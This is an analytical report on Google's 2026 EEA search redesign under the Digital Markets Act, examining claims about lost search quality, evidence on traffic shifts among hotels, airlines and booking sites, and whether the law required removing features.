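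To qualify, a site must serve people in the EEA, publish relevant information or offer translation, and be an authoritative source or a specialist in its field. Google gives major media outlets and commercial weather services as examples. Sites can apply through a form and need no special code or feed. Google's ranking algorithms order the sites based partly on the user's location and language, following principles the company calls non-discriminatory.

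The carousel may be older than the redesign. Google published its page about the carousel on 8 September with the rest of the instructions, but gave no launch date.

The two approaches roughly follow the two routes the Commission had left open in July. For hotels, Google cut back its own results and gave rivals a prominent unit. For sport, it kept its own pane and added small tiles beside it for rival sites such as Kicker. A tile shows far less than a pane with the full score, so the approach to sport leaves a much larger gap between Google and its rivals.

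The carousel also doesn't match the list of nine services in the Commission's July decision. It covers sport and translation, which are on the list, but adds weather and finance. Games are on the list as well, but they have no entry in Google's *Regional differences in Search experience*, a table of the special features available in each region.

### Which countries and which searches

The redesign applies across the EEA, which includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as well as the EU. Google's instructions consistently refer to the EEA, as does its email about holiday homes. Fox told Reuters that users "outside the EU" would not be affected, but was probably using "the EU" loosely. Britain and Switzerland are outside the EEA and keep the old results.

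Whether Google's holiday-home unit appears depends on where the person is searching from. In Lamba's example, a traveller in London looking for a villa in Marbella still sees the unit, while one in Paris doesn't. The new units seem to work the same way, since Google describes them as available to users in the EEA. A booking site based outside the EEA can take part if it serves people there. In its email, Google gave a start date of "as early as September 8", so the change probably reached some users later than others.

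Restaurants are the main point of confusion about which searches the redesign covers. Foo said the carousel of suppliers included them, but Google's list at launch covered only hotels, flights, ground transport and products. Parts of Google's instructions are written for a longer list. They give plumbers as an example of a direct supplier and explain how the aggregator unit gets its data for local businesses, although neither kind of search was on the list.

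Google announced on a separate page for partners that it would add the same two units to local searches, which it defines as searches for dining, services such as beauty salons, and things to do. The aggregator unit would replace existing units there, and vertical search services would compete to fill it using the same kind of property feed as they do for hotels. Google gave no launch date. Foo may have been describing the whole plan, while Google's list covered what was already working.

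Google's table now lists "Places sites", its 2024 unit of links, only for Türkiye, but Search Engine Journal notes that Google hasn't said whether it retired the European version. Penycate found that a block for hotels' own websites had replaced the unit in hotel searches. The sliding rows attached to ordinary links are still available for restaurants.

Fox also complained in his interview that Google had been "forced to pull back on spam protections" in Europe. He was probably referring to a separate change on 28 August, eleven days before the redesign, when Google adjusted how it enforces its site reputation policy in the EEA. The policy is meant to stop websites from exploiting their own good ranking by publishing other companies' material. It affects which pages rank well in ordinary results, not the layout of the hotel or flight units.

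## Is it the largest loss of quality in Google Search's history?

The September redesign has probably made hotel searches slower for many Europeans. It is much harder to say whether this is the largest loss of quality in Google Search's 29 years. Google has not published a figure for the size of the drop, and nobody outside the company has a consistent record of search quality to compare it with.

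### What Google said

Foo attributes the claim about the 29-year history to Google without naming anyone, and The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* attributes it to an unnamed official. Nick Fox told Reuters on the record that the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" and remove features people rely on every day. His claim is more modest because he didn't rank the changes against anything in Google's past, and it could be true even if the loss were fairly small.

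In May 2026, when the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that a large fine was coming, Google told Reuters that the changes it had already made under the DMA were the "biggest downgrade in the product's history", according to SiliconANGLE's *EU reportedly plans to fine Google over search practices* (2026). In September, Google made the same claim about the new changes.

The two claims can both be true, since a later change can be worse than an earlier one. Together they imply that the two largest losses of quality in Google Search's history both came from complying with the same law, less than three years apart. That is believable if the ranking includes only Google's deliberate changes, because companies rarely remove popular features on purpose, but much less obvious if it includes everything that can make results worse, such as spam, extra advertising and wrong answers from AI.

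In TechFinitive's *Google moans that regulators are ruining search*, the journalist Nicole Kobie argues that websites' aggressive efforts to rank well have damaged Google's results far more than regulators have. She doesn't measure that damage, which would be hard to do. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), a comparison of Google, Bing and Apple on programming questions, reports that the last major large-scale study of search quality used data from 2011. It also calls on researchers to agree on robust criteria for quality, which they still lack.

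### Google's own tests

Google's main evidence is a test of the new page with "millions of users" in Europe. The company told Reuters that these users were highly dissatisfied because they had to retype their queries to find what they wanted. Google hasn't published its method, as The Next Web points out. The public doesn't know which countries the test covered, how Google measured dissatisfaction, or how many more people retyped a query than before.

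Google also has not identified the page it used for comparison, which could change the result a good deal. Comparing the new page with the one Europeans had in August 2026 would isolate the effect of the redesign, while comparing it with the page Americans see would also include the effect of the 2024 changes and would probably make the loss look larger.

The number of users makes the test sound more conclusive than it is. A very large sample lets a company detect very small differences. If a million people used each version of the page, and the share who found a suitable hotel fell from 80% to 79.8%, the difference would be statistically significant, although hardly anyone would notice it.

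Google disclosed slightly more about its 2024 hotel test. Bethell reported that people were less satisfied, took longer to find hotels, ran more searches and gave up more often. He gave a figure for the traffic that hotels lost, but not for any of these effects.

Search Engine Roundtable (2026) presents this as a test of the changes Google has now made, but the 2024 page had plain links to booking sites, with hotel rates and a photo, and neither of the new units.

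The 2024 test was also short. Google published the results on 12 December, sixteen days after Skift reported on the test. People often dislike a new layout at first because they don't know where things are, and a test of a few weeks can't easily show whether the problem will last.

### What a retyped query shows

Google would record a second query whether the first results page lacked what the user needed or helped her make progress. Suppose a woman searches for "hotels Lisbon", finds no prices for her dates, and then searches for "hotels Lisbon 9 to 12 October". The old calendar would have saved her the second search. If she instead finds a hotel she likes in Expedia's list and searches for it by name, she is making progress.

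Kobie, crediting Ars Technica with the point, notes that Google has elsewhere cited the growing number of searches as evidence that people like its AI features. Search Engine Roundtable makes a similar complaint. Google isn't necessarily being inconsistent, because asking an AI feature a new question is different from repeating a failed search. But a simple count of searches doesn't separate the two. Google would need to show that people were retrying the same search, and preferably that fewer of them eventually found what they wanted.

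Researchers have independently studied a similar case. In early 2024, Google stopped letting people in the EU click from the map on its desktop results page to Google Maps. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, a study in the journal Marketing Science, compares 25 EU countries with 27 countries outside the EU during 2023 and 2024. The researchers subtracted the change outside the EU from the change inside it to try to separate the effect of the new page from general trends.

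Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% in the EU countries. Total visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, but desktop visits from unpaid search results rose by about 40%. Many people therefore seem to have typed an extra query and reached Google Maps anyway. The researchers suggest that some stopped searching Google for a particular shop and went to Google Maps first.

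The extra queries therefore reflected an inconvenience, but not a failure to find the map. In its response to a Commission consultation on the DMA, Google (2025) described users frustrated enough to resort to "clunky workarounds", and linked to a browser extension that adds a Maps button to the results page. This is good evidence that some people were annoyed, but the Marketing Science researchers could not measure annoyance because they worked from outside estimates of searches and visits.

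The same may be true of hotels, although losing the comparison tools could mean more than one extra query. A traveller who wants the cheapest decent room in Lisbon doesn't yet know which site or hotel has it, while someone who wants Google Maps knows where she is going and can get there with one extra query.

### What Europeans said in surveys

The survey Google cites most covered 5,000 people in 20 EU countries. Nextrade Group, a research firm, conducted it for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google. The association's European arm, CCIA Europe, published the results in *Most Europeans Find Online Experience Worse Under DMA, Consumer Survey Reveals* (2025).

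Two-thirds of respondents said finding things online now took extra clicks or more complicated queries. Among frequent searchers, 61% said they spent up to 50% more time on searches than before the DMA, a range that includes slight increases.

Google told the Commission that "six in ten European consumers" had to search longer, but that figure applies only to frequent searchers. It also reported that 42% of people who travel at least once a month found flight and hotel results less helpful, and that 33% of consumers said search results in general had become less relevant. The 33% figure is the closest of the three to a measure of search quality, and about two-thirds of consumers did not report a decline.

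Nextrade conducted the survey in April and May 2025, according to Brussels Signal's *‘EU’s Digital Markets Act makes internet worse,’ most Europeans say* (2025). Respondents therefore had to remember how Google had worked more than a year earlier. They also had to separate the DMA's effects from other changes online since then, which few people could do reliably. Nextrade questioned only people in the EU, so there is no way to tell how many Americans or Britons would have made the same complaints about pages the DMA hadn't touched.

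Kilcoyne (2025), in *European Consumers Are Right to Complain About the DMA*, replies that these perceptions match real changes to the products. He points out that 35% of respondents thought map services had become worse, and that Google had made Maps harder to reach from its search page. This is a reasonable answer on maps, and the rise in searches for "Google Maps" supports it. His argument doesn't show how much longer people spend searching.

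Another survey shows how differently such figures can be presented. For *What About Us?* (2025), the Brussels think tank ECIPE surveyed consumers in seven Central and Eastern European countries and found that 39% thought everyday online tasks had become more cumbersome since the DMA. ECIPE put this finding under the heading "limited impact on user experience", while CCIA Europe called its own findings "stark". ECIPE is itself critical of the law, which it says has failed to achieve its aims. The report acknowledges support from industry partners and says that they had no influence over the findings.

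Both surveys predate the September redesign by more than a year. They provide some evidence that the 2024 changes annoyed people, but none about the new page.

### How much a traveller has lost

The best evidence that the redesign matters comes from an independent study of the features people used before it. Near Media's *Search Marketing Implications for European Hotel Suppliers* (September 2024) examined the hotel searches of 300 European consumers asked to plan an imaginary long weekend. The earlier DMA layout was already in place when the study was published.

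People filtered most often by dates and price. Nearly two in three filtered by price or mentioned it as a reason for their choice. Fewer than half of the interactions with Google's hotel results led to a click away from Google, partly because people used the results to rule hotels out. German participants looked at three hotels on average before choosing one.

The redesign removed these tools from Google's results for individual hotels. A traveller who wants to compare prices for her dates now probably has to repeat the search on several booking sites. This is clearly slower for anyone with fixed dates and a limited budget.

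The prices in the booking sites' listings may also be harder to compare than they look. The Next Web describes a notice on Google's earlier booking units in the EU that told users the booking partner had customised the price based on factors such as their type of device, so two people could see different prices for the same room. It isn't clear whether the notice also applies to the new units.

However, Google still lets booking sites show prices in their listings, so travellers can often see some prices before they click. Near Media's participants already relied heavily on booking sites, especially Booking.com, and were more likely to look at photos there than on Google or hotels' own websites. People who would have used a booking site anyway may now get there sooner.

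Some evidence also suggests that people like seeing more than Google's own material. The Marketing Science study cites a 2019 experiment by Kim and Luca, in which users preferred Google results that showed reviews from several platforms to results that showed only Google's reviews. The redesign gives other companies more space but opens only one site's listings at a time, so it offers less of the variety those users liked.

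Comparisons with the old page should also consider its faults. Ars Technica notes that people outside Europe who search for hotels have to scroll a long way past sponsored links and Google's own booking tools to reach the ordinary results. That page is convenient for comparing prices, but less so for finding an independent travel guide or a small hotel's website.

Another problem with the claim about Google's whole history is that the redesign's two new units appear only for travel and product searches in the EEA. If, to use invented figures, these made up 5% of all searches and their quality fell by 20%, average quality across all searches would fall by 1%. A gradual increase in spam that made every search 2% worse would lower average quality by twice as much, though it would attract far less attention.

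Google could therefore be right that no single change has made hotel searches so much worse, but wrong about the search engine as a whole. It hasn't said whether its claim is about hotel searches or the whole search engine.

Google also designed the page, ran the tests and decided which test results to release, while opposing the Commission's demands. The Next Web argues that a company that dislikes a remedy can implement it "joylessly" and has a reason to complain loudly about it. The test results may still be true, but Google's control and motive are good reasons to want the data, especially since a badly designed page would produce the same dissatisfaction as a bad law.

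### A test that would settle it

Nobody outside Google appears to have published a user test, an academic study or usage data on the September page. Most of the independent evidence is screenshots and first impressions from journalists and search specialists, some of which may not describe the finished page. On launch day, Android Authority used a VPN to appear to be in another country and still found Google's own services at the top of some flight and hotel results.

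The Commission's July decision doesn't fill the gap, because the Commission judged Google's units by what they do and did not measure users' satisfaction.

A good test would randomly give people in the EEA one of three pages:

- the page Google used there until September 2026
- the September redesign
- the page Google shows outside the EEA

The first two would show what the redesign changed, and the third would show the combined effect of everything Google has done under the DMA. Researchers would give everyone the same tasks, such as finding a room in Lisbon for three specific nights for under €150 a night. They wouldn't mention the DMA, because people who know a law changed the page may judge the law instead of the page.

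The most important measure would be how many people found a suitable room they could book. Researchers should also record how long the search took, what the room cost and how satisfied people were. A page that takes a minute longer but leads to a room €30 cheaper isn't obviously worse. Retyped queries would also be worth recording if the researchers separated repeated attempts from new questions.

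A study would need only about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%. With 100 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a drop of around 18 percentage points or more. Near Media's *Is Google's DMA Compliance DOA for Local Searches in Europe?* is an example of a small study. It found that 40% of 100 people in Ireland who were asked to look for a restaurant never scrolled far enough to see Google's 2024 unit of links to comparison sites.

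The participants should use their assigned page for several weeks, so researchers can see whether the problems fade as people get used to it. An outside organisation should run the test and publish its plan in advance, including the measure it will use to judge the result.

If Google wouldn't cooperate, researchers could repeat the Marketing Science study's approach. Britain and Switzerland kept the old page, so they could compare how searches changed there and in the EEA after 8 September. They would have to allow for Google's change to its spam policy in the EEA eleven days earlier, and for any differences in when each country got its AI features. They could count extra searches this way, but would still need to ask people whether they were satisfied.

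European law may help researchers get better data. *The enshittification of online search?* points to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms, which gives researchers access to data from very large search engines. The DMA also requires Google to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, but only with competing search engines. The paper suggests that it should be possible to estimate how long logged-in users take to find information.

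Even a good test of the September page couldn't show that the redesign caused the largest loss of quality in Google Search's 29 years, because researchers can't run the same test on Google's earlier changes. Google may have results from experiments it ran before making those changes. If it published them with the results for the redesign, using the same measure of quality, outsiders could check how the redesign compares with other changes in the years those experiments cover.

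## Which businesses gain traffic and which lose it?

After Google's 2024 changes, European hotels got fewer clicks and bookings from Google's hotel service, though they seem to have recovered most of the lost bookings through other links. Low-cost airlines and smaller flight comparison sites gained visitors. Forecasts and a few company results are available for the September 2026 redesign, but nobody appears to have published measurements of which businesses have gained or lost traffic since.

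### Google's 30% figure

On launch day, Google said its past changes under the DMA had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, Foo reported. Google expected the new changes to hurt businesses too, but gave no number. Skift suggested that booking data for the next quarter might confirm "the 30% shift Google is citing", but that figure describes the effect of the earlier changes, while the new data would reflect the latest redesign.

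The figure goes back at least to Google's post on the trade-offs of the DMA, and Google has changed its wording since. The table compares the post with a November 2024 statement that PhocusWire quoted, Google's 2025 response to the Commission's consultation, and Foo's report.

| Date | Who lost traffic | What fell, and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, in the original post | Hotels, which "are concerned" | Direct booking clicks, by "as much as 30%" |
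| November 2024 | Airlines, hotels and small retailers, which "have reported" the loss | Free direct booking clicks, by "as much as 30%" |
| September 2025 | Hotels, travel services and restaurants | Online traffic, by "up to 30%" |
| September 2026 | European businesses | Free, direct booking traffic, by 30% |

Foo's wording presents a concern among hotels as a fact about European businesses. It also omits "as much as", although Foo may have shortened what Google told her. The 2025 wording is the broadest because it refers to hotels' online traffic, which includes visitors who never used Google.

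In that 2025 response, Google supported the figure with a link to its own earlier post. The post includes no data and doesn't specify the number of hotels, any dates beyond "since our compliance changes", or whether the comparison was with the previous year or with other countries. The omission is strange because Google can count the clicks it sends to hotels and doesn't need to rely on their concerns.

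### What Mirai measured

Mirai, a technology company that helps hotels sell rooms on their own websites, has published data that support a very similar figure. In *DMA implementation sinks 30% of clicks and bookings on Google Hotel Ads*, Javier Delgado used data on 3,450 hotels to compare markets covered by the DMA with markets outside it, from 1 January to 22 April 2024. Clicks in the DMA markets fell by 30% relative to the others, and direct bookings fell by as much as 36%.

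Both percentages cover only Google Hotel Ads, which hotels use to show their own rates and availability in Google's hotel results. They exclude guests who found the hotel through an ordinary link or typed in its web address. PPC Land and others have reported the 36% as a fall in all direct bookings with hotels, which would be a far bigger loss.

The study's main strength is its comparison with other markets, which removes some of the trends that affected hotels everywhere. But Google began the changes on 19 January, so the published period includes only 18 days before them. Travel seasons also differ between regions, and Mirai's clients may not be typical hotels.

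In a later analysis, *Who are the winners and losers of Google's implementation of the DMA?*, his colleague Pablo Delgado reports that clicks and bookings from Google's hotel service had been growing by an average of 14% both inside and outside the EU. After 19 January, the EU figure dropped to as low as −17%. That drop of 31 percentage points roughly matches the 30% in the headline.

If hotels' clicks would otherwise have kept growing by 14%, the 30% gap is a reasonable estimate of how much the changes reduced their traffic from this one channel. Clicks actually fell by about 17% from the year before, and the rest of the gap is growth that didn't happen.

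Google's 30% and Mirai's 30% may not be independent findings. Mirai says it has worked directly with Google, the EU and the hotel industry on the DMA since 2022, so Google may have got its number from Mirai or from the same hotels. Vakil, an entrepreneur in direct hotel booking, cites both figures in a submission published by the British government, and estimates there that EU hotels lose €400 million to €800 million in revenue a year. PhocusWire also put the two figures side by side.

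There is no proof of that, and the two figures don't cover exactly the same thing, since Google's later wording refers to free clicks while Mirai measured an advertising product. Still, only Mirai has shown any data, so until Google publishes its own, it seems best to count the two figures as one piece of evidence.

Hospitality Net's *The EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) is changing Google Search* does cover free clicks in the same months. It compares 1 January to 28 April 2024 with the same period of 2023 for independent hotels and small hotel groups in the EU. Clicks on Google's free booking links fell by 41%, revenue from those links by 32%, and unpaid search traffic to hotel websites by 20%. There was no comparison group outside the EU, so some of the fall may have had other causes. But the figures suggest that some hotels did lose 30% or more of their free booking clicks.

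### How much hotels got back

A guest who can't find a hotel's price in Google's hotel unit may still click on the hotel's advertisement or its ordinary link. The effect on the hotel depends on how many guests do this and how many book through Booking.com instead.

Pablo Delgado first looked at other price comparison services in the 120 days before and after the change. Google's hotel service lost the equivalent of 2% of hotels' direct bookings. Trivago and Tripadvisor, which also send guests to hotels' own sites, made up a quarter of that loss (0.5%). He had no data on the other three-quarters. Trivago's share rose by 36%, but from a low base.

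He then extended the period to eight months on either side and used Google Analytics to trace all direct bookings at more than 3,000 properties. Pablo Delgado, in *DMA impact on hotels*, gives these changes in where EU hotels' direct reservations came from, in percentage points:

- Google's hotel service: down 4.5, from 13.4% to 8.9%
- Ordinary Google results: up 2.0
- Paid traffic, mostly Google advertisements: up 1.5
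- Other comparison services: up 0.2

The gains add up to 3.7 points, which offset 82% of the loss and leave a gap of 0.8 points. Delgado concludes that hotels lost 0.8% of their direct reservations, probably to booking sites. This is much less alarming than his company's 36%, and he says the impact isn't huge.

Even the 0.8% is less certain than it looks, because it comes from shares of direct bookings. Shares add up to 100%, so if these four sources lost 0.8 points, another direct source, such as people typing in the hotel's address, must have gained them. If every source had lost a tenth of its bookings to Booking.com, the shares wouldn't have changed. Delgado notes that he was measuring shifts in traffic more than absolute numbers. Measuring how many guests switched to booking sites would require hotels' total bookings, including those from Booking.com and Expedia.

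Google also gained from the hotels' losses, because some hotels replaced free or cheaper traffic with advertising. In Hospitality Net's sample, unpaid Google traffic fell from 66% to 57% of hotels' direct revenue, while the share from paid Google campaigns rose. The DMA can't explain all of this, since paid traffic also grew outside Europe, where Delgado found that it rose by 20% to 12.7% of bookings.

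### What it costs one hotel

Suppose a hotel takes 40 direct bookings a month at €120 each, and 36% of them move to a booking site that charges 15% commission:

- Bookings that move: 40 × 36% = 14.4
- Their value: 14.4 × €120 = €1,728
- Commission: €1,728 × 15% = about €259 a month

The number of bookings, the price and the commission are all assumptions. A 10% commission would cost the hotel €173, and a 20% commission would cost it €346. The example also assumes that every guest still books this hotel at the same price, and it leaves out any savings on Google's advertising fees.

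The most doubtful assumption is that 36% of all direct bookings move, because Mirai's 36% applies only to bookings through Google's hotel service. The cost is very different if the hotel resembles the average in Mirai's later data:

| What moves to the booking site | Bookings a month | Commission a month |
|---|---|---|
| 36% of all direct bookings | 14.4 | €259 |
| 36% of bookings from Google's hotel service (13.4% of direct bookings) | 1.9 | €35 |
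| 0.8% of all direct bookings | 0.3 | €6 |

The bottom row accounts for guests who came back through other links, so it is probably closest to what an average hotel experienced after 2024, subject to the caveat about shares. A hotel that depended heavily on Google's unit could be much closer to the top row. If guests chose a different hotel, the original hotel would lose the full €120, not just the commission, though the other hotel would gain.

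### The test with plain links

Google has published its traffic data for one experiment, a short test of plain hotel links in Germany, Belgium and Estonia that began on 25 November 2024. The test applied to users in those countries wherever the hotel was, so someone in Berlin searching for a hotel in Bangkok also saw the plain page (Google, *A temporary Search experiment for hotel results in Germany, Belgium and Estonia*, 2024).

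Bethell reported on 12 December that hotels had lost more than 10% of their traffic, while traffic to intermediaries had stayed largely flat. Google said the loss affected hundreds of thousands of European hotels, and it stopped the test.

This result was bad news for both sides. The comparison sites that had asked for a plainer page gained almost nothing from it. Google has argued that the DMA sends hotels' customers to intermediaries, but in this test intermediaries didn't gain the clicks that hotels lost. Bethell reported that more people gave up, which would explain some of the lost clicks. Others may have gone straight to a booking site they already knew, which Google's data on search clicks wouldn't show.

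The test compared the plain page with the one Europeans already had, so the 10% loss would come on top of any losses from early 2024. It also measured traffic, not bookings. Skift expected some people to see the experiment as gamesmanship, since Google chose a bare page unlikely to please anyone. The choice of page doesn't make the result false, but it limits what we can infer from it about better designs or the September 2026 page.

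### Flights turned out differently

The best independent study suggests that airlines don't suffer in the same way as hotels, although Google has said they do. Calzada and colleagues, one of whom works at the European Commission's research centre, studied what happened after Google removed its Flights unit in March 2024. They compared traffic in France, Germany, Italy and Spain with traffic in Britain and the United States from November 2023 to December 2024.

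On computers, unpaid visits from search engines to airline websites rose by about 6.5% compared with countries outside the EU. Low-cost airlines gained about 14%, and the less prominent ones gained 27%. Traditional network airlines gained about 4%. But airlines' total traffic hardly changed, so part of the gain may have come from people reaching the same site by a different route.

Flight comparison sites gained more, about 21% in unpaid search visits and 15% in total traffic. The three largest sites in each country had no significant gain, while smaller sites gained about 23% in search visits. At least for flights, this contradicts Google's claim that the changes mainly helped a small number of successful intermediaries.

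On phones, the change for airlines wasn't statistically significant. Comparison sites gained about 19%, but the researchers advise caution because traffic trends in the two groups of countries already differed before the redesign. All the figures are estimates by Similarweb, a company that tracks web use through consumer panels, and they count visits rather than ticket sales.

Airlines gained traffic while hotels lost it, probably because the old units led to different places. Clicks in the Flights unit went to Google Flights, so removing it freed up clicks for airlines and comparison sites to compete for. The hotel unit also kept people on Google, but it showed hotels' own prices and gave people a way to book directly. Hotels lost some of that direct-booking traffic when Google weakened the unit.

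The evidence for other services is thinner and mostly concerns visibility. Calzada and colleagues describe a study by Püplichhuisen and Sirries (2025) of about 27,000 product search terms between 2022 and 2024. A new unit of links to comparison sites nearly tripled those sites' presence on results pages, but at the same time Google launched another product unit that appeared more often and in a better position. Püplichhuisen and Sirries concluded that the second unit offset the gain.

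Rival map services gained little when Google removed its map links. According to Calzada and colleagues, *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* found a modest rise in searches for Apple Maps and no significant change for Bing Maps.

### The €114 billion estimate

Google also cites a far larger estimate, that the DMA could cost European businesses up to €114 billion in revenue. The estimate comes from a study for the Digital Markets Competition Forum, which is academically based but receives funding from large technology companies such as Meta, according to heise online's *Google*. The study launched at an event held by the trade group CCIA.

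According to CCIA, Carmelo Cennamo, a professor who co-wrote the study, told the audience that the upper estimate of annual losses was €114 billion, or an average of 0.64% of turnover in the sectors covered. The loss could reach about 3.5% in some sectors, depending on how intensively businesses use digital tools. Accommodation and hospitality were the most exposed.

The study estimates how much revenue businesses could lose if the DMA makes large platforms less useful to them, not how many visitors from Google they have lost. According to Google's summary, the losses come from five sources: reaching fewer customers, less personalisation, higher transaction costs, the loss of useful links between services, and weaker incentives for platforms to invest. Several of these have little to do with the layout of search results. Google's summary includes no offsetting gains, such as the extra visitors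 to low-cost airlines.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The estimate ranges from €1 billion to €14 billion for accommodation and from €4.4 billion to €59 billion for retail, so the top of each range is more than thirteen times the bottom. Cennamo's two figures also imply that the sectors' combined turnover is nearly €18 trillion, so changing the assumed loss by a tenth of a percentage point changes the total by about €18 billion.

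Descriptions of these losses often obscure the fact that they are estimates. In its response to the Commission, Google says businesses "could face" such losses, which is fair. CCIA (2025) quotes its policy manager, Maria Teresa Stecher, saying that the DMA's side effects "cost" the economy up to €114 billion a year, as if someone had observed the loss. Vakil's estimate for hotels covers only search and is generous if it relies on the 30% figures, yet it is below even the bottom of the study's range for accommodation. The €114 billion figure is a reason to study the DMA's costs, but it isn't useful evidence about who gains or loses from the results page.

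### What Google's rivals say they lost

The figures for booking and comparison sites predate the redesign. In July 2025, a group of European travel technology organisations cited a distribution study by HOTREC, the European hotel and restaurant association. According to PPC Land (2026), the study showed "Google's hotel usage" rising from 37% in 2013 to 80% in 2023. This probably means the share of hotels using Google's hotel service, not the share of bookings. The group also put Google Flights' market share in Germany at 22.2%.

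The HOTREC figures show how important Google had become to hotels before its DMA changes, which helps explain why a change to one box could hurt them. Because the figures end before those changes, they can't show what the changes did. They also don't establish that Google grew by favouring itself, since hotels may have joined simply because the service worked. There is some evidence of harm to rivals in flight search. Calzada and colleagues cite Chiou (2017), who found that Google's entry had reduced traffic to rival fare comparison sites.

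Pablo Delgado found that Google's hotel service still produced more than 80% of EU bookings from price comparison services after the changes, down from 86%. All Google sources together brought in almost two-thirds of hotels' direct reservations.

Some rivals said the 2024 changes had hurt them. Google announced new proposals that November after smaller competitors complained of falling traffic, according to 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers' *Google plans to adjust how platforms like Booking.com and Airbnb appear* (2024). The flight comparison site Skyscanner also reported losses, but Calzada and colleagues found no significant change in its unpaid search traffic, so the losses may have come from elsewhere.

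Google and its rivals disagree partly because they use different baselines. Google compares traffic before and after March 2024, while its rivals compare their traffic with what they would have had if Google had never favoured its own services. A before-and-after study can't measure that difference, because Google was already favouring its services before March 2024. Rivals may eventually have to estimate it in court, since PYMNTS reports that lawyers and litigation funders expect the July fine to encourage more private lawsuits.

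### Since September 2026

Rail, airline and hotel organisations were the groups most worried about the new page. On 23 July 2026, the day of the fine, they welcomed the decision that led to the redesign as a milestone for fair digital markets, but their *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) warned of "a serious risk" that Alphabet's solutions would structurally favour intermediaries over direct suppliers. They feared that direct offers would become less visible, that suppliers would depend more on intermediaries, and that companies that had invested in selling directly would lose out. They asked for accurate prices and fair visibility for everyone, including direct suppliers.

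The statement has no traffic figures, but the redesign confirmed part of the fear, because the hotels' own unit lacks live prices and depends on the booking sites' unit. The organisations objected to Alphabet's proposals and wanted the DMA applied differently, but Google cites their members' losses as an argument against the law itself.

Early reactions split most clearly over holiday homes. Lamba reports that Patrick Andrae, chief executive of the holiday-home comparison site HomeToGo, welcomed the removal of Google's unit as a silver lining for fair competition. A German host replied by asking what hosts like him had won. Neither had traffic data yet, and people who used Google's unit won't necessarily go to a comparison site instead.

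For hotels and flights, the 2024 results are only a rough guide. That year, smaller flight comparison sites gained from a row of links that showed several sites side by side. The new unit expands one site's listings and collapses the rest, so the site that Google ranks first could take most of the clicks. If that is usually Booking.com or Expedia, the redesign could favour large intermediaries, unlike the earlier one. If the order varies a lot between searches, smaller sites could still do well.

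Company results don't yet show which businesses gain or lose traffic. Trivago (2026) announced growth of 16% for the third quarter, its seventh consecutive quarter of double-digit growth. But the new page was live for at most 23 of the quarter's 92 days, and trivago's referral revenue in developed Europe had already grown by 14% in the second quarter. Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, should be one of the main winners if Google is right. Its revenue fell by 1% in the third quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *Booking Holdings Q3 Profit Falls; Issues Q4 Outlook* (2026), but this isn't evidence against Google's claim either, because the results are worldwide and include many bookings made before September.

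The fourth quarter will be the first full quarter under the redesign. Company-wide revenue will still be a poor measure of its effect, because advertising, exchange rates and the travel season also affect revenue. A much better measure would be hotel bookings by guests in the EEA, split between hotels' own websites and booking sites, and compared with bookings by British guests. Mirai already has most of the data on direct bookings, and Booking.com and Expedia have the data on bookings through booking sites.

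## Did the law require Google to remove features?

The DMA required Google to stop treating its own hotel comparison tool better than those of Booking.com or Expedia. Google could comply by removing the tool or by giving rivals an equivalent place on the page. The law does not require Google to hide hotels' prices or weaken their links. But if Google shows many hotels side by side with live prices, it risks creating another comparison service.

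### Google's case

On the day of the July fine, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, published *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*. He wrote that Google was having to remove features "like instant pricing and direct availability for hotels, flights, and restaurants" to comply. He blamed a group of complainants that he described as small and self-serving. PPC Land disputes that the group was small, because 18 European industry organisations had demanded a decision against Google in March.

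Walker's one-paragraph statement doesn't explain why compliance has to take this form, but the July decision suggests an argument. Filtering and comparing offers make a hotel unit useful, but they also make it a distinct service under the Commission's test. So as Google improves the unit, Article 6(5) applies to it more clearly, and Google has to offer its rivals more in order to keep it.

A phone screen has little room for Google to show rival services alongside its own. Suppose Google's hotel unit fills the screen and ten booking sites run similar services. If Google gave each of them a unit of the same size, a traveller would scroll through eleven screens of hotels before reaching an ordinary link. If it expanded only one unit at a time, the site in first place would get most of the clicks and the others would complain. Removing Google's own unit is simpler, and it is safer because Google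 could face daily penalties if its attempt at equal treatment failed.

Google also argues that the affected businesses want incompatible things. After a workshop with them on 7 and 8 July 2025, Oliver Bethell wrote on LinkedIn that "competing interests continue to pull us in different directions," according to *Google Fails To Resolve EU Search Dispute, Faces Major Antitrust Risk* (Kumaresan, 2025). He wanted to end the debate without letting the preferences of a few outweigh what Search offers to millions of users and businesses. By September 2025, Google had made more than 40 submissions to the Commission on ways to comply with Article 6(5) and held over 300 meetings with industry.

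The conflict is real, but the workshop was a poor test of how serious it is, because both designs Google presented there put vertical search services at the top and hotels, airlines and restaurants further down. Hotels had no chance to respond to a design that treated them better. One of their main requests in the *Joint Industry Statement* a year later was for accurate prices, and it isn't obvious that showing a price on a hotel's own link would deny Booking.com equal treatment.

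Google has also been inconsistent about how much choice it had. In its 2025 response to the Commission's consultation, it wrote that it "was required to change how it displays its search results", but it also complained that the Commission fails to recognise that there may often be "more than one route to compliance", in which case Google chose the route it took.

### Höppner's reply

Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer at the firm Geradin, responded to Google in September 2025, a year before the redesign. He wrote that the DMA doesn't force a search engine "to remove direct links to hotels, flights, and restaurants" or to push suppliers down the page. According to PPC Land, he argued that Google chose a design that set suppliers against intermediaries, and that Google then attributed the result to the law.

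Höppner has worked for Google's opponents for years. He discloses in *Self-Preferencing in Online Search under Article 6(5) DMA* (2024) that the book grew out of an expert opinion for the price comparison site Idealo. He has also represented two German publishers' associations and the shopping company Visual Meta as complainants in the Google Shopping case.

Höppner is right about links. Google doesn't favour itself by linking to the Hotel Amigo's website, and it kept such links in the supplier unit. But Walker was complaining about prices and availability, which Höppner's remark doesn't cover.

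Höppner's book gives Google more support on prices and availability than his public comments do. He would treat a group of results as a separate service whenever it brings businesses together for people to discover or compare, whether those businesses are hotels or booking sites. Other signs of a separate service are date selectors, filters, and photographs combined with prices. On this reading, a row of hotels in Porto with pictures and live prices is a comparison service even if users can't filter it, and Google may show it only if it gives its rivals an equivalent opportunity.

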